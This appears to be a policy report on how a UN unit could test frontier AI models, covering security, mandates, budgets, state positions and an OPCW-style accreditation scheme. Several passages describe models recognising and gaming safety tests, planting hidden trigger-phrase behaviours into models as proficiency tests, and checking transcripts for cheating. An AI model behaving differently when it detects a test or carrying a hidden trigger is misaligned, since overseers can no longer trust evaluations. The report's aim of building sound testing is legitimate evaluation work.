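A requirement that testers hold security clearances would be the most awkward condition. Governments, not the UN, grant clearances, and they usually reserve the highest ones for their own citizens. If the United States accepted only American clearances and China only Chinese ones, only people from each country would test its models, which would defeat the purpose of a UN test. The unit could instead vet all its staff to one published standard and let developers inspect the process. It could accept reasoned objections to individual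 engineers while refusing to exclude anyone because of their nationality.

A secure site is easier to provide. It would need a separate network, locked rooms without telephones, accounts that expire when a test ends, and a record of every file that staff open. Charnock and colleagues list many of these measures as routine in other industries.

Developers would also want an enforceable promise of secrecy. A 1946 convention makes the UN immune from lawsuits in national courts, so a company couldn't simply sue it for leaking a model's design. The unit would have to offer binding arbitration, and its donors might have to guarantee any award, since a leak could cost a company far more than the unit's budget.

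A developer would ask to read the report before publication. Some deletions are reasonable, since a working attack described in a report to 193 governments would reach every intelligence service that wanted it. The unit could give the developer five working days to ask it to remove trade secrets and dangerous instructions, but no say over the conclusions. Each report should state how many passages the unit removed and why.

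There appear to be no published costs for meeting such conditions at a body of this kind. The table uses rough assumptions and the P-4 staff cost of $218,000.

| Added security | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Secure rooms and separate network | $2 million to build, spread over five years | $400,000 |
| Guards day and night | Five people at $60,000 | $300,000 |
| Two more security officers | P-4 cost | $436,000 |
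| A lawyer for access agreements and licences | P-4 cost | $218,000 |
| Vetting | Ten new staff a year at $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Logging systems and trial break-ins | Outside contractors | $250,000 |
| Tests on developers' premises | Two visits a year by four engineers for 30 days | $108,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1.8 million** |

The total would add about a fifth to the $8.5 million a year the unit would spend on staff and compute. Storing a closed model's weights would cost much more. Five people to watch the network around the clock would add another $1.1 million a year, not counting any chips the unit bought. The unit would do better to test the model at the developer's site, because few companies would hand over the weights, their most valuable property, for a test they could host themselves.

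Money won't help if a company agrees to a test and then stalls. The company might supply the version without safeguards only in the third week, or allow so few simultaneous attempts that the unit can't finish most tasks. The unit should start counting its 30 days only when everything the company promised is working, and publish the dates on which it requested and received each item. If the unit regularly gets closed models only after release, its tests come too late to influence a launch.

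### Three requests

Suppose the unit asks OpenAI for its next closed model, and OpenAI agrees if the US government doesn't object. The unit signs the security terms and applies for advice on export rules three months ahead. The government takes its 30 days and approves the UN as a partner. The unit then gets a version of the model without safeguards, access to its written reasoning, and a special interface for fine-tuning it. If the partner stage again lasts 12 days, OpenAI has to either delay its launch by 18 days or launch before the report is ready. It would probably launch, so the unit should send its most serious findings to both OpenAI and the government on day 10. If the government refuses, the unit has to wait for the public version and can say little about what the model would do without its safeguards.

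To test a closed Chinese model, the unit could ask Baidu for access to ERNIE 5.0, which 荣 gives as an example of a closed model above the 2-trillion-parameter threshold. Under the draft, the unit could use Baidu's public interface straight away, without an export licence. That would be enough to test safeguards and run some hacking tasks, but Baidu could read every prompt, so the unit should keep back its best private tasks. Testing a version without safeguards would require Baidu's consent and, in practice, probably Beijing's. The unit could then offer to examine the model's internal workings on Baidu's premises, so the weights would not have to be sent abroad. Beijing might well ask whether Washington had allowed the same for an American model. The unit's best answer would be to offer every developer the same written terms, but this would do little to persuade Beijing if OpenAI had already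 refused them.

The unit could test an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro without negotiating access, because DeepSeek has published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fit on the 16 chips that the unit would rent for about $46,000. A model with somewhat more than 2 trillion parameters, such as Kimi K3, might need 24 chips and cost about $69,000 to test. The unit could disconnect the machines, remove the model's safeguards, record activations and use all its private tasks. China's draft exempts weights that are already public, and the American framework doesn't restrict open models after release. However, the US government has considered limits on hosting Chinese models, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that talks on restricting their use were continuing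 separately. Renting chips from a supplier outside the United States would therefore be safer.

Even with the weights, the unit wouldn't know what data DeepSeek had used or what the company's own tests had found. It would also get the model on the same day as everyone else, so a criminal who downloaded it then would have 30 days to use it before the unit reported.

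## The mandate and the money: what states would have to agree

A UN team could download DeepSeek's weights without permission, but to test them it would need an employer, the legal power to sign contracts and a budget. According to the United Nations, Guterres said in July that the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, both from 2024, "gave us the mandate". Those agreements led to the Panel and the Global Dialogue, but neither is supposed to test anything, so a testing unit would need a new mandate.

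### Five legal routes

| Route | What it requires | What it can confer | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office created by the Secretary-General | No vote, unless it needs money from the regular budget | Staff and the power to make agreements with willing developers | Envoy on Technology: announced June 2020, in post January 2021 |
| General Assembly resolution | A majority of states voting; two-thirds on budget questions | A mandate of its own, but no power over companies | Syria evidence mechanism: vote in December 2016, head appointed July 2017 |
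| Specialised agency | A constitution, ratifications and an agreement with the UN | Its own members, governing body and budget | UNIDO, for industrial development: text April 1979, 80 states, agency status December 1985 |
| Treaty body | A negotiated treaty and ratifications | Binding duties and rights of inspection | Chemical Weapons Convention: signing January 1993, 65 ratifications, in force April 1997 |
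| Body outside the UN that reports to it | A founding treaty, or registration under national law | Its own staff rules, and whatever powers its founders give it | IAEA: text October 1956, 18 ratifications, in force July 1957 |

The Secretary-General could set up a testing unit fastest, by appointing its head and collecting donations in a trust fund. Guterres created his technology envoy's office this way, and the General Assembly did not agree to turn it into the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies until December 2024. But a later Secretary-General could close the testing unit just as easily, and would come under pressure to do so after its first unwelcome report.

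An Assembly resolution would protect the unit better. The Assembly created the Syria mechanism, which collects evidence of war crimes, by 105 votes to 15, with 52 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it. Donations funded the mechanism at first, and it moved to the regular budget in 2020. So the Assembly can set up a technical body against the wishes of powerful members. But it couldn't make Syria admit the investigators, who worked for years from material that other people had gathered. An AI unit created this way would likewise need developers' consent to test closed models.

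UNIDO had existed as an Assembly body since 1966 when states decided to make it a specialised agency, and the change still took more than six years. On that timetable, an AI agency with a founding text agreed in 2027 would open in about 2033. But states could follow the same sequence, starting with a small Assembly unit and converting it into an agency once they had seen its work.

Only the treaty route could oblige governments to open their companies' laboratories, but it is also the easiest to block. The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 can't enter into force until 44 specific states ratify it, and the United States and China are among those that have not. Its preparatory commission has nevertheless built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which is funded by signatories and has detected North Korea's nuclear tests. An AI treaty could include a similar commission, so that engineers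 could start work before the last government ratified.

A body outside the UN does not have to wait for ratifications if its founders register it as a foundation. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, called for a global fund against AIDS in April 2001, and the Global Fund opened in Geneva as a Swiss foundation in January 2002. A testing foundation could report to the Assembly once a year. Who sat on its board would determine whether Indonesia or Brazil trusted it as much as a UN body.

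### What the calls of autumn 2026 commit anyone to

The version of the September Call that Finland's president published on 21 September lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). The number of countries reached 21 the next day and 32 by 20 November, according to Global Issues. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed as of 22 September, Stanciuc reported.

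The Call asks companies for safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", but does not specify who would make the testing mandatory. It asks governments to coordinate standards, report serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to "trusted evaluation". It also asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. A government can sign all this without promising money, a law or a vote. The proposed institution would not necessarily run tests, though without them it would be hard to know when a model had crossed a threshold.

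The Paris Call of 9 November contains firmer language. Its first signatories were nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers were not among them. Two weeks later, President Macron counted 18 leaders of states and governments and 11 "AI leaders", according to allAfrica.

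The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols and results. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to have a way of shutting down models under their control. The shutdown commitment includes models in training and internal use, so it covers cases like the Hugging Face attack.

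The Paris Call's most useful clause for a UN tester commits developers to "support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices and arrangements. OpenAI could tell the example unit that its agreement with the American testing centre already satisfies the clause. The text sets no deadline or penalty, and it assigns the technical work to existing networks of national institutes. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the Paris Call lacks enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Macron has since suggested making agreement to its principles a condition of access to markets.

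At Bridgetown on 23 November, Guterres asked states to "begin discussions" on an AI risk management framework, and he wants them to finish within a year. allAfrica says the proposed framework includes common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models". This is the closest a Secretary-General has come to requesting what the example unit would do. But the UN had planned no negotiated outcome for the summit. Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said countries would use the framework to build their own safety infrastructure, and described it as neither a treaty nor regulation. A government could therefore support the whole framework and still expect national institutes to do all the testing.

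### Where the main groups of states stand

The United States has opposed a central authority all year. In February the Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. In June Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, urged countries to pursue "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). At the Security Council's meeting on frontier AI on 23 September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

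The same administration accepts looser arrangements. In February it joined China and 84 other countries in a summit declaration in New Delhi that listed voluntary initiatives and made no concrete commitment to regulate, according to The Star's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). It has also made what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. So the United States might ignore, rather than campaign against, a UN unit that only measured models, with the developer's consent and no say over their release. American officials could still object that their own centre already tests these models and that a UN office would be an easier target for spies, so the unit would need a good answer about security.

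China takes the opposite position on the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that developing countries should have a greater say, Xinhua reported. He also criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology, a phrase that could describe a network of Western safety institutes. But he said nothing in that report about opening Chinese models to outside testers, and Beijing gives up little by supporting the UN until someone asks it to allow such testing.

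China is also promoting its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025 and which now exists in Shanghai. Fu called it the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. If its members gave it a testing role, states might face two rival laboratories, each trusted by half the world. A UN unit could reduce that risk by agreeing early to exchange test methods with Shanghai, much as it would with London.

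The European Commission's president and several EU governments signed the September Call. The EU already has a legal power to evaluate models sold in its market, so it needs a UN tester less than most, but it would gain a common standard that also reached countries outside its market. France, which did not sign in September, preferred its own initiative with companies as partners. The United Kingdom's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a single set of global safety standards (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Those standards could give the unit tests to run, or the effort could move the subject to the G20, where most UN members have no seat.

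The G77, the developing countries' group at the UN, has 134 members, enough to pass a resolution or reach a two-thirds majority on a budget question. In the negotiations on the Compact, it pressed for finance, technology and an equal voice, and gave testing frontier models a much lower priority. Kenya and South Africa belong to the group and signed the September Call, so the group's priorities are compatible with testing. But a delegate from a country with one data centre could reasonably ask why the UN should spend $200,000 on an engineer to study an American model when the same money would train 50 officials. The unit could win support by taking trainees from such countries and running the local-language tests that their centres design.

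Small states have a more immediate interest, because they buy AI but have almost no influence over how companies make it. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants buyers to be able to cut off a model in an emergency as "a condition of the sale". She also agreed that a laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. Both ideas depend on evidence about what an agent did or could do, which Barbados can't collect by itself. Gill, citing the World Bank, said high-income countries have 500 computer incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

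Some developers have asked for more than most governments have. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed to the Council evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A diplomat drafting a mandate could reasonably ask both men whether their companies would give a UN unit the same access as a national institute.

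### Who follows Guterres

Whoever leads the UN in 2027 will inherit the framework talks, but in early December nobody knew who that would be. The Security Council recommends a candidate, who needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto, and the Assembly then makes the appointment. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), an Associated Press report of 4 December, gives the results of the tenth straw poll:

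| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Discouraging votes from permanent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica, UN trade chief | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates, diplomat | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, Guyana, UN ambassador | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina, head of the IAEA | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Each of the four faced at least one possible veto. If the deadlock lasts beyond 31 December, some diplomats expect an under-secretary-general to act as caretaker, who would be unlikely to set up a laboratory. Apart from one candidate's call for nuclear-style regulation, which AFP reported in September, there is little evidence of how a new Secretary-General would treat the idea of an AI agency. Grossi knows well what an inspectorate can do. The Emirates' foreign minister signed the September Call, but that is weak evidence of what a former Emirati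 diplomat would do in office.

An office that Guterres created in his last weeks as Secretary-General would be hard to rely on, because it would have no General Assembly mandate and his successor would have no stake in it.

### What the example unit would cost in all

Compute, staff and security come to $10.3 million a year. The unit would also need offices for 33 people (the 30 staff, two more security officers and a lawyer), travel, and translation of its reports into the UN's six official languages. The table includes an assumed $1 million for these.

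| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Compute | $1.5 million |
| Staff on the ordinary UN scale | $7.0 million |
| Security and access | $1.8 million |
| Offices, travel and translation | $1.0 million |
| **Total if states pay through the regular budget** | **$11.3 million** |
| The UN's usual 13% charge for administering donations | $1.5 million |
| **Total if donors pay** | **$12.8 million** |

A separate foundation that matched salaries of $400,000 would need about $14.3 million. All three totals are well below the roughly $80 million a year that Britain spends on its institute, and are a small fraction of the IAEA's verification budget.

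The UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, about 7% less than the year before, and the unit would take 0.33% of it. States fund this budget according to a fixed scale based mainly on national income. The United States would owe 22% of the unit's cost, or $2.5 million a year, and China 20%, or $2.3 million. The poorest members would each owe 0.001%, or $113.

The UN doesn't have the cash for even this small a budget. Members owed it a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, most of it owed by the United States, and in January 2026 Guterres warned that the organisation could run out of money by July. When dues arrive late, the Secretariat holds back spending across its departments, even if the Assembly has approved it. If it held back 20% of the unit's budget, the unit would lose $2.3 million, which is more than its whole compute bill. The unit would still have to pay its staff, so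 it would probably cut the tests.

New work also has to compete for money while existing work is being cut. The Assembly keeps a contingency fund for mandates it adds during a budget period, normally 0.75% of the budget, or about $26 million. The unit would use more than 40% of that. Budget negotiators usually seek consensus, so any large contributor has a chance to delay the item or reduce its funding.

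### How each kind of money affects independence

**Assessed dues**, the compulsory contributions to the UN's regular budget, would best protect the unit from being singled out by one state, because no state chooses what its share pays for. The United States couldn't withdraw $2.5 million from the unit alone after a harsh report on an American model. It could withhold dues from the whole UN, as it already does, which would affect the unit along with everything else the budget funds. But the committee that negotiates the budget can cut a unit's posts one at a time, so a government that disliked the cyber tests would only have to argue, in a year of cuts, that four cyber specialists were too many.

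States could divide the dues differently. The UN's shipping agency bills its members largely by the size of their merchant fleets, so an AI body might bill by computing power. The Panel puts the US share of computing power in the largest known clusters at 75%, so the United States would owe $8.5 million of the $11.3 million. This looks fair, but the body would lose three-quarters of its dues if the United States didn't pay.

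**Voluntary contributions** arrive sooner. If the 32 states behind the September Call shared the donor-funded total equally, each would pay $400,000 a year. In practice Germany would pay more and Moldova less, but the sum is small enough that refusing to pay would cast doubt on a signatory's commitment. However, donors attach conditions and change their minds. By 2022, assessed dues provided less than a fifth of the World Health Organization's budget, and donors had tied much of the rest to their own priorities, leaving some programmes well funded and others with almost nothing. Its members then agreed to raise the assessed share to half over several years.

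An AI unit could avoid the worst of this by accepting only unearmarked money, capping each donor at 20% of the budget and asking for five-year pledges. Those pledges would total $64 million. The unit should also hold a year's costs in reserve so that it could finish its tests if a donor left. The United Nations University's funding model is safer still. The Assembly adopted the university's charter in 1973, Japan pledged $100 million for an endowment, and the university takes nothing from the regular budget. If the AI unit withdrew 4% a year, it would need an endowment of $320 million. That is a lot for 30 people, but it is less than a third of the lowest target for the global fund.

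**Company money** is the easiest to raise but also the hardest to defend. Six tests a year would cost $12.8 million in total, or about $2.1 million a model, which a leading developer could easily afford. Drug regulators have a similar arrangement. The European Medicines Agency gets about nine-tenths of its income from fees, and it can do so because a company must pay to have its medicine assessed and can't sell it in the EU without approval. A developer that volunteers for a UN test could withdraw at any time. Fees would therefore be secure only once governments made the test compulsory, perhaps through the rule on market access that Macron suggested.

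Until then the unit should take no cash from developers. It could accept free use of a model while testing it, provided every developer offered the same. This would lower the unit's compute bill and give companies little extra power, since a developer can stop a test by refusing access whether or not it helps pay for the test.

### A resolution that could pass

The most promising course is an Assembly resolution for a small unit that begins on pledged donations and moves partly to assessed dues after three years, as the Syria mechanism did. The resolution would have to let the unit publish findings without any government's approval, choose models by a published rule and sign access agreements in its own name. It should also state that the unit can't license models or forbid their release. The unit wouldn't have those powers anyway, and ruling them out explicitly answers the main American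 objection.

A UN testing unit could start hiring in 2028 if states approved it in that year's budget, which they would normally settle in December 2027. Before then, the Global Dialogue meets in New York in May, and the General Assembly will later review the Global Digital Compact.

The resolution would probably have enough votes too. If states voted as they did on the Panel in February, it would pass with far more than a two-thirds majority. The harder decision for its sponsors would be whether to call a vote at all. If they hold out for consensus, the United States can use the negotiations to remove the unit's right to publish or reduce the unit to a register of other people's tests. If they outvote the United States, they get the mandate they want but publicly defeat the government that can stop OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from sharing their unreleased models. Sponsors who care most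 about closed models should accept a weaker text to keep Washington from opposing the unit, so long as the text preserves the right to publish. If the United States won't accept even that, these sponsors lose little by calling a vote, because the unit would have started with open-weight models anyway.

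## Having others run the tests for the UN

Washington might object less to a UN body that relied on governments' existing laboratories instead of running tests itself. The UN would choose the questions, set the rules for answering them and judge the results. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) offers a roadmap that would suit this division of work. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, wrote the article for Fortune with Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, after the two led the discussions on safe AI at the Global Dialogue in July.

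Under this proposal, developers would release new systems only after independent tests against agreed capability thresholds, but the proposal doesn't assign those tests to the UN. The UN would write a common safety baseline, drawing on existing texts such as the G7's code of conduct and engineers' technical standards. A trust fund would help officials and researchers from poorer countries take part in the talks. A few countries would also try out rules together in cross-border sandboxes, as financial regulators already do.

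The roadmap does not specify who would count as an independent tester, or how a government without one could tell good tests from bad. Chemical weapons inspectors have dealt with both problems for almost 30 years.

### How chemical inspectors use national laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has its own laboratory in the Netherlands, but it sends samples to national laboratories when on-site analysis isn't enough. At a chemical plant, an inspector asks staff to take a sample while she watches. According to an OPCW poster from about 2014, the inspection team divides the sample into eight portions. It analyses two on site, keeps five in case outside laboratories need them, and gives one to the inspected state, which can use it to contest the result.

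If the team leader recommends outside analysis, the OPCW's Director-General chooses the laboratories. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, requires at least two. The OPCW's secretariat compiles their results in the inspection report and describes the equipment and methods they used. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the secretariat doesn't publicly name the laboratories that worked on a case, in order to protect their independence.

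The OPCW has approved, or "designated", 29 laboratories in 24 countries to analyse environmental samples such as soil, though four of them were temporarily suspended as of March 2026, according to its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). A separate list for biomedical samples had 18 laboratories in 14 countries in August 2024, according to its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2024). Both lists include laboratories in the United States, China, Russia and Iran, and many of them belong to armed forces or defence ministries, so these governments accept that a rival's military chemists may analyse the evidence.

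They can do so partly because every laboratory has to keep proving its competence. For environmental samples, a laboratory needs outside accreditation and must have taken at least three of the last five proficiency tests. Its three most recent grades must be three As, or two As and a B. It normally has to take a test every year, and it receives no real samples while under suspension. A laboratory with a 90% chance of doing well in any one test would have only a 73% chance (0.9³) of doing well in three in a row.

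The latest test ran from October 2025 to March 2026. A South Korean laboratory prepared samples containing seven chemicals, and a Spanish one helped to grade the answers. Participants in these tests also get a blank, which is similar material with nothing added, and a control containing known chemicals, according to slides on the website of AFAD, Türkiye's disaster agency. OPCW (2026) reported that 12 of the 25 laboratories it graded identified all seven chemicals and got an A, eight missed one and got a B, and five got lower grades. A Hungarian laboratory named all seven but got a D, because its data did not adequately support any of them. The OPCW publishes the grades with the laboratories' names. A laboratory that makes a mistake must explain the cause and the remedy before it can take the next test.

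The UN already has a less formal scheme of its own, the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which dates from 1987 and investigates alleged use of chemical, biological and toxin weapons. It has no standing team of investigators and relies on experts and laboratories that states nominate. According to Spiez Laboratory's *UNSGM Designated Laboratories Workshop Report* (2025), governments began building the laboratory network only in 2015 and held its first joint exercise two years later. Before a laboratory can receive a real sample, it has to sign an agreement with the UN, probably within days and with its own government's approval. Swiss and American experts have drafted a template. An AI scheme should have its agreements ready before the first model arrives, because negotiating them afterward could take up most of its 30 days.

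### An AI version of the scheme

A proficiency test for AI evaluators would need an equivalent of the hidden chemicals in OPCW tests. The UN could train several hidden behaviours into an open-weight model, such as giving wrong answers to chemistry questions unless the prompt contains a certain phrase. Each institute would get this model along with a blank, which had only harmless extra training, and a control, whose planted behaviour the institute already knew. The institute would have to support each finding with transcripts and report within 15 days, the limit OPCW (2025) sets for biomedical tests.

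An institute that reported a planted behaviour in the blank would fail. Even chemistry laboratories make such errors. Spiez Laboratory reports that 4 of 27 laboratories gave false positives when they tested samples for a toxin in a recent OPCW trial. If two laboratories made such errors independently at that rate, both would err about 2% of the time ((4/27)² ≈ 0.02). AI institutes that use the same free software and public tasks are less independent, so they could easily make the same mistake.

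Further training for one model would cost about $67,000 at the example unit's prices, so a round with three models would cost about $200,000. The OPCW holds two environmental tests a year, so a new laboratory needs about 18 months to pass three, which is too slow for AI. Four rounds a year would cost the UN about $800,000 and let the first institutes qualify in nine months.

To examine a real model, the UN would choose at least two qualified institutes, ideally from different political blocs. It would give them the same question and the same private set of tasks, which none of them had seen, and would fix the token limit and number of attempts. The institutes would submit their results separately, and the UN would open them together and publish how closely the results agreed.

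A simple percentage could make agreement between two institutes look better than it is. Suppose each runs the same 100 hacking tasks and gets the model to solve 20, with 12 solved at both. They agree on 84 tasks, but with so many failures, they would agree on about 68 by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). The model solved 28 tasks for at least one institute. The UN should publish all these figures and count every success that has a sound transcript, because the model evidently can do all 28 tasks.

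### Why a model is harder to share than a soil sample

The scheme works best with open-weight models, because two institutes can download exactly the same file. The developer of a closed model runs it and might serve the institutes different versions. To check, they could send the same prompts on the same day and compare the replies, which would expose a large difference between versions but perhaps not a small one.

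Even if developers were willing, the rule about political blocs would conflict with export controls. The American government is very unlikely to let a Chinese state laboratory use an unreleased OpenAI model without safeguards, or Beijing to allow the reverse. A more realistic rule for closed models would require one tester from outside the developer's home country, perhaps from Singapore or India. The UN could keep the stricter rule for open-weight models, because an American and a Chinese institute can each test those at home.

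OPCW inspectors can also compare a sample with a database of over 5,000 compounds, according to the organisation's poster. AI evaluators have no such catalogue of dangerous abilities, and no fixed amount of effort after which they can say that an ability is absent. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising a test to nearly matching American ones. While reasoning about one scenario, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote that it was probably fictional. If a model recognises one institute's test more easily than another's, the two institutes may get different results even if neither has made a mistake.

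### What national AI institutes have done together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it around the time of a December 2025 meeting in San Diego. The United Kingdom coordinates its work, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

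The network has held three joint testing exercises. In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers led trials of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. They tested its general knowledge, its ability in several languages and whether it made up facts that were not in a text it had to use.

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led an exercise, published in February 2025, that tested AI models' safeguards in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry. The participants gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round the safeguards. The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm. People and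 AI models also graded some of the same replies differently, so two institutes could report different scores for the same model simply because only one used automatic grading.

The next exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking (Australia's Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The participants used public tasks and a mix of open and closed models, and were more interested in how to test agents than in the scores. The nine participants that AISI lists do not include the United States.

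These exercises show that institutes on five continents can agree on a set of tasks and run them together, but not how often two institutes reach the same conclusion about the same model. No figure for this appears to have been published, so a UN scheme would have to measure it from the start.

The network has made some progress towards common rules. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance document, which members completed around a meeting in Seoul in July. The document covers how to choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, improve elicitation and log results. The UN could attach it to a testing contract, which would be quicker than negotiating its own text or waiting for the register of evaluation standards that the United Nations report proposed in 2024.

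### China's place outside the network

China is not a member and is developing its own system. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the authorities had begun building a benchmark to test models for problems such as data leaks and invented facts. That month, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, with Guterres present, according to *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (Xinhua, 2026).

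Independent tests of Chinese models would be especially useful because their developers publish so few safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released since 2021, only 31 had a published safety result, and only nine had one by the day of release. The companies may have run other tests privately.

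In September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to keep discussing AI safety and proposed a system to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Neither government would have to let the other test anything. Researchers from both countries have begun to study what more the two governments could do (Shih, Song et al., *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 2026).

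A UN scheme could invite a Chinese laboratory to take the same proficiency test as everyone else, much as the OPCW does, so China wouldn't have to join a network led by Britain. Chinese institutes also organised exercises for laboratories in the Secretary-General's Mechanism in 2022 and 2024. The UN could ask China to prepare one round of the AI test and an American or European institute to prepare the next.

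### The people the UN would still need

Someone at the UN has to write the question, prepare the proficiency tests and notice when a contractor has done poor work. A team of eight could do this: two evaluation engineers, one specialist for each of the three risks, a statistician, a security officer to protect the private tasks, and a head. The team would cost $1.9 million a year at the example unit's average staff cost. Rented chips, repeat tests, offices and travel might bring the total to $2.4 million.

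The team couldn't read all 5,000 attempts from a standard test, but it could check a random sample. If a model cheated in 2% of its attempts, a sample of 200 transcripts would have a 98% chance of including at least one case of cheating (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). Reading them would take 50 hours at 15 minutes each. The team should also repeat a few tasks itself, especially ones the model failed, to see whether better elicitation changed the result. Its engineers would need to spend part of each year running full tests at a national institute, because otherwise they would soon lose the skill to judge tests run by others.

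### Four designs compared

The table compares the example unit with three cheaper designs, each of which includes the team of eight. Its figure for commissioned tests is based on ten people working for a month on each test, at $350,000 per person per year, plus $250,000 for compute. Each test would then cost about $540,000, and twelve tests, two for each of six models, would cost $6.5 million. In the last design, two UN observers would attend six tests a year.

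| Design | Cost per year | Speed | Access needed | Independence | Value to countries without an institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own laboratory | $11.3 million | Poor at first: hiring could begin in 2028 | UN agreements with every developer of closed models | Good, if its funding is secure | Good: it can test what they ask about |
| Commissioned tests | $8.9 million | Good: existing teams do the work | The testers' own, plus permission to share results | Fair: the UN sets the question, but the testers decide how hard to try | Good: it can commission tests in their languages |
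| Accreditation of testers | $3.2 million | Fair: nine months to qualify the first ones | None for the UN | Fair: it proves competence, not honesty | Fair: they learn whose results to trust |
| UN observers at national tests | $2.6 million | Good, once a government agrees | Consent from the host government and developer | Poor: the host chooses the model and the question | Poor: they learn only that a test was done properly |

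Commissioning two testers for every model saves little money compared with running a UN laboratory. Commissioning tests becomes much cheaper if a national institute already plans to test the model and lets the UN add questions. The UN could also save money by paying for a second tester only when the first result is alarming or disputed.

A rival developer would have the skill to test a model, but also an interest in finding faults. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had nearly agreed to test each other's public models earlier that year. The UN could learn from such a test, but shouldn't count either company as one of its two independent testers.

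Sending observers costs little, but they would see only what the host let them see. Inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty are not allowed to operate a plant, but they can ask the staff to carry out a particular operation or analysis in front of them. A UN observer would need a similar right, for example to request 20 more attempts at a task or the full transcript of a failure.

Accreditation is the best place to start, because it needs no access to closed models and would give the UN a list of testers it could later hire. Commissioned tests of open-weight models could follow within a year.

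### Dependence on national institutes

Most of the network's members are rich, so a scheme built on them might only present their opinions as the UN's. The OPCW has a similar imbalance, with designated environmental laboratories in only 24 of its 193 member states, but it helps other laboratories qualify by pairing them with experienced ones and exchanging staff. In its latest test, Nigeria's food and drug agency got a B, the same grade as a Japanese military laboratory, and Kenya and Tanzania were trial participants. An AI institute in Lagos could take a proficiency test on open-weight models by renting chips for about $46,000. Passing wouldn't give it access to OpenAI's systems, but would make its findings on open-weight models and local languages harder to dismiss.

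National institutes also serve their own governments. NIST (2026), the parent agency of the American testing centre, wrote in February that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. That is normal for a government agency, but it means the UN should write its own questions and choose its own testers.

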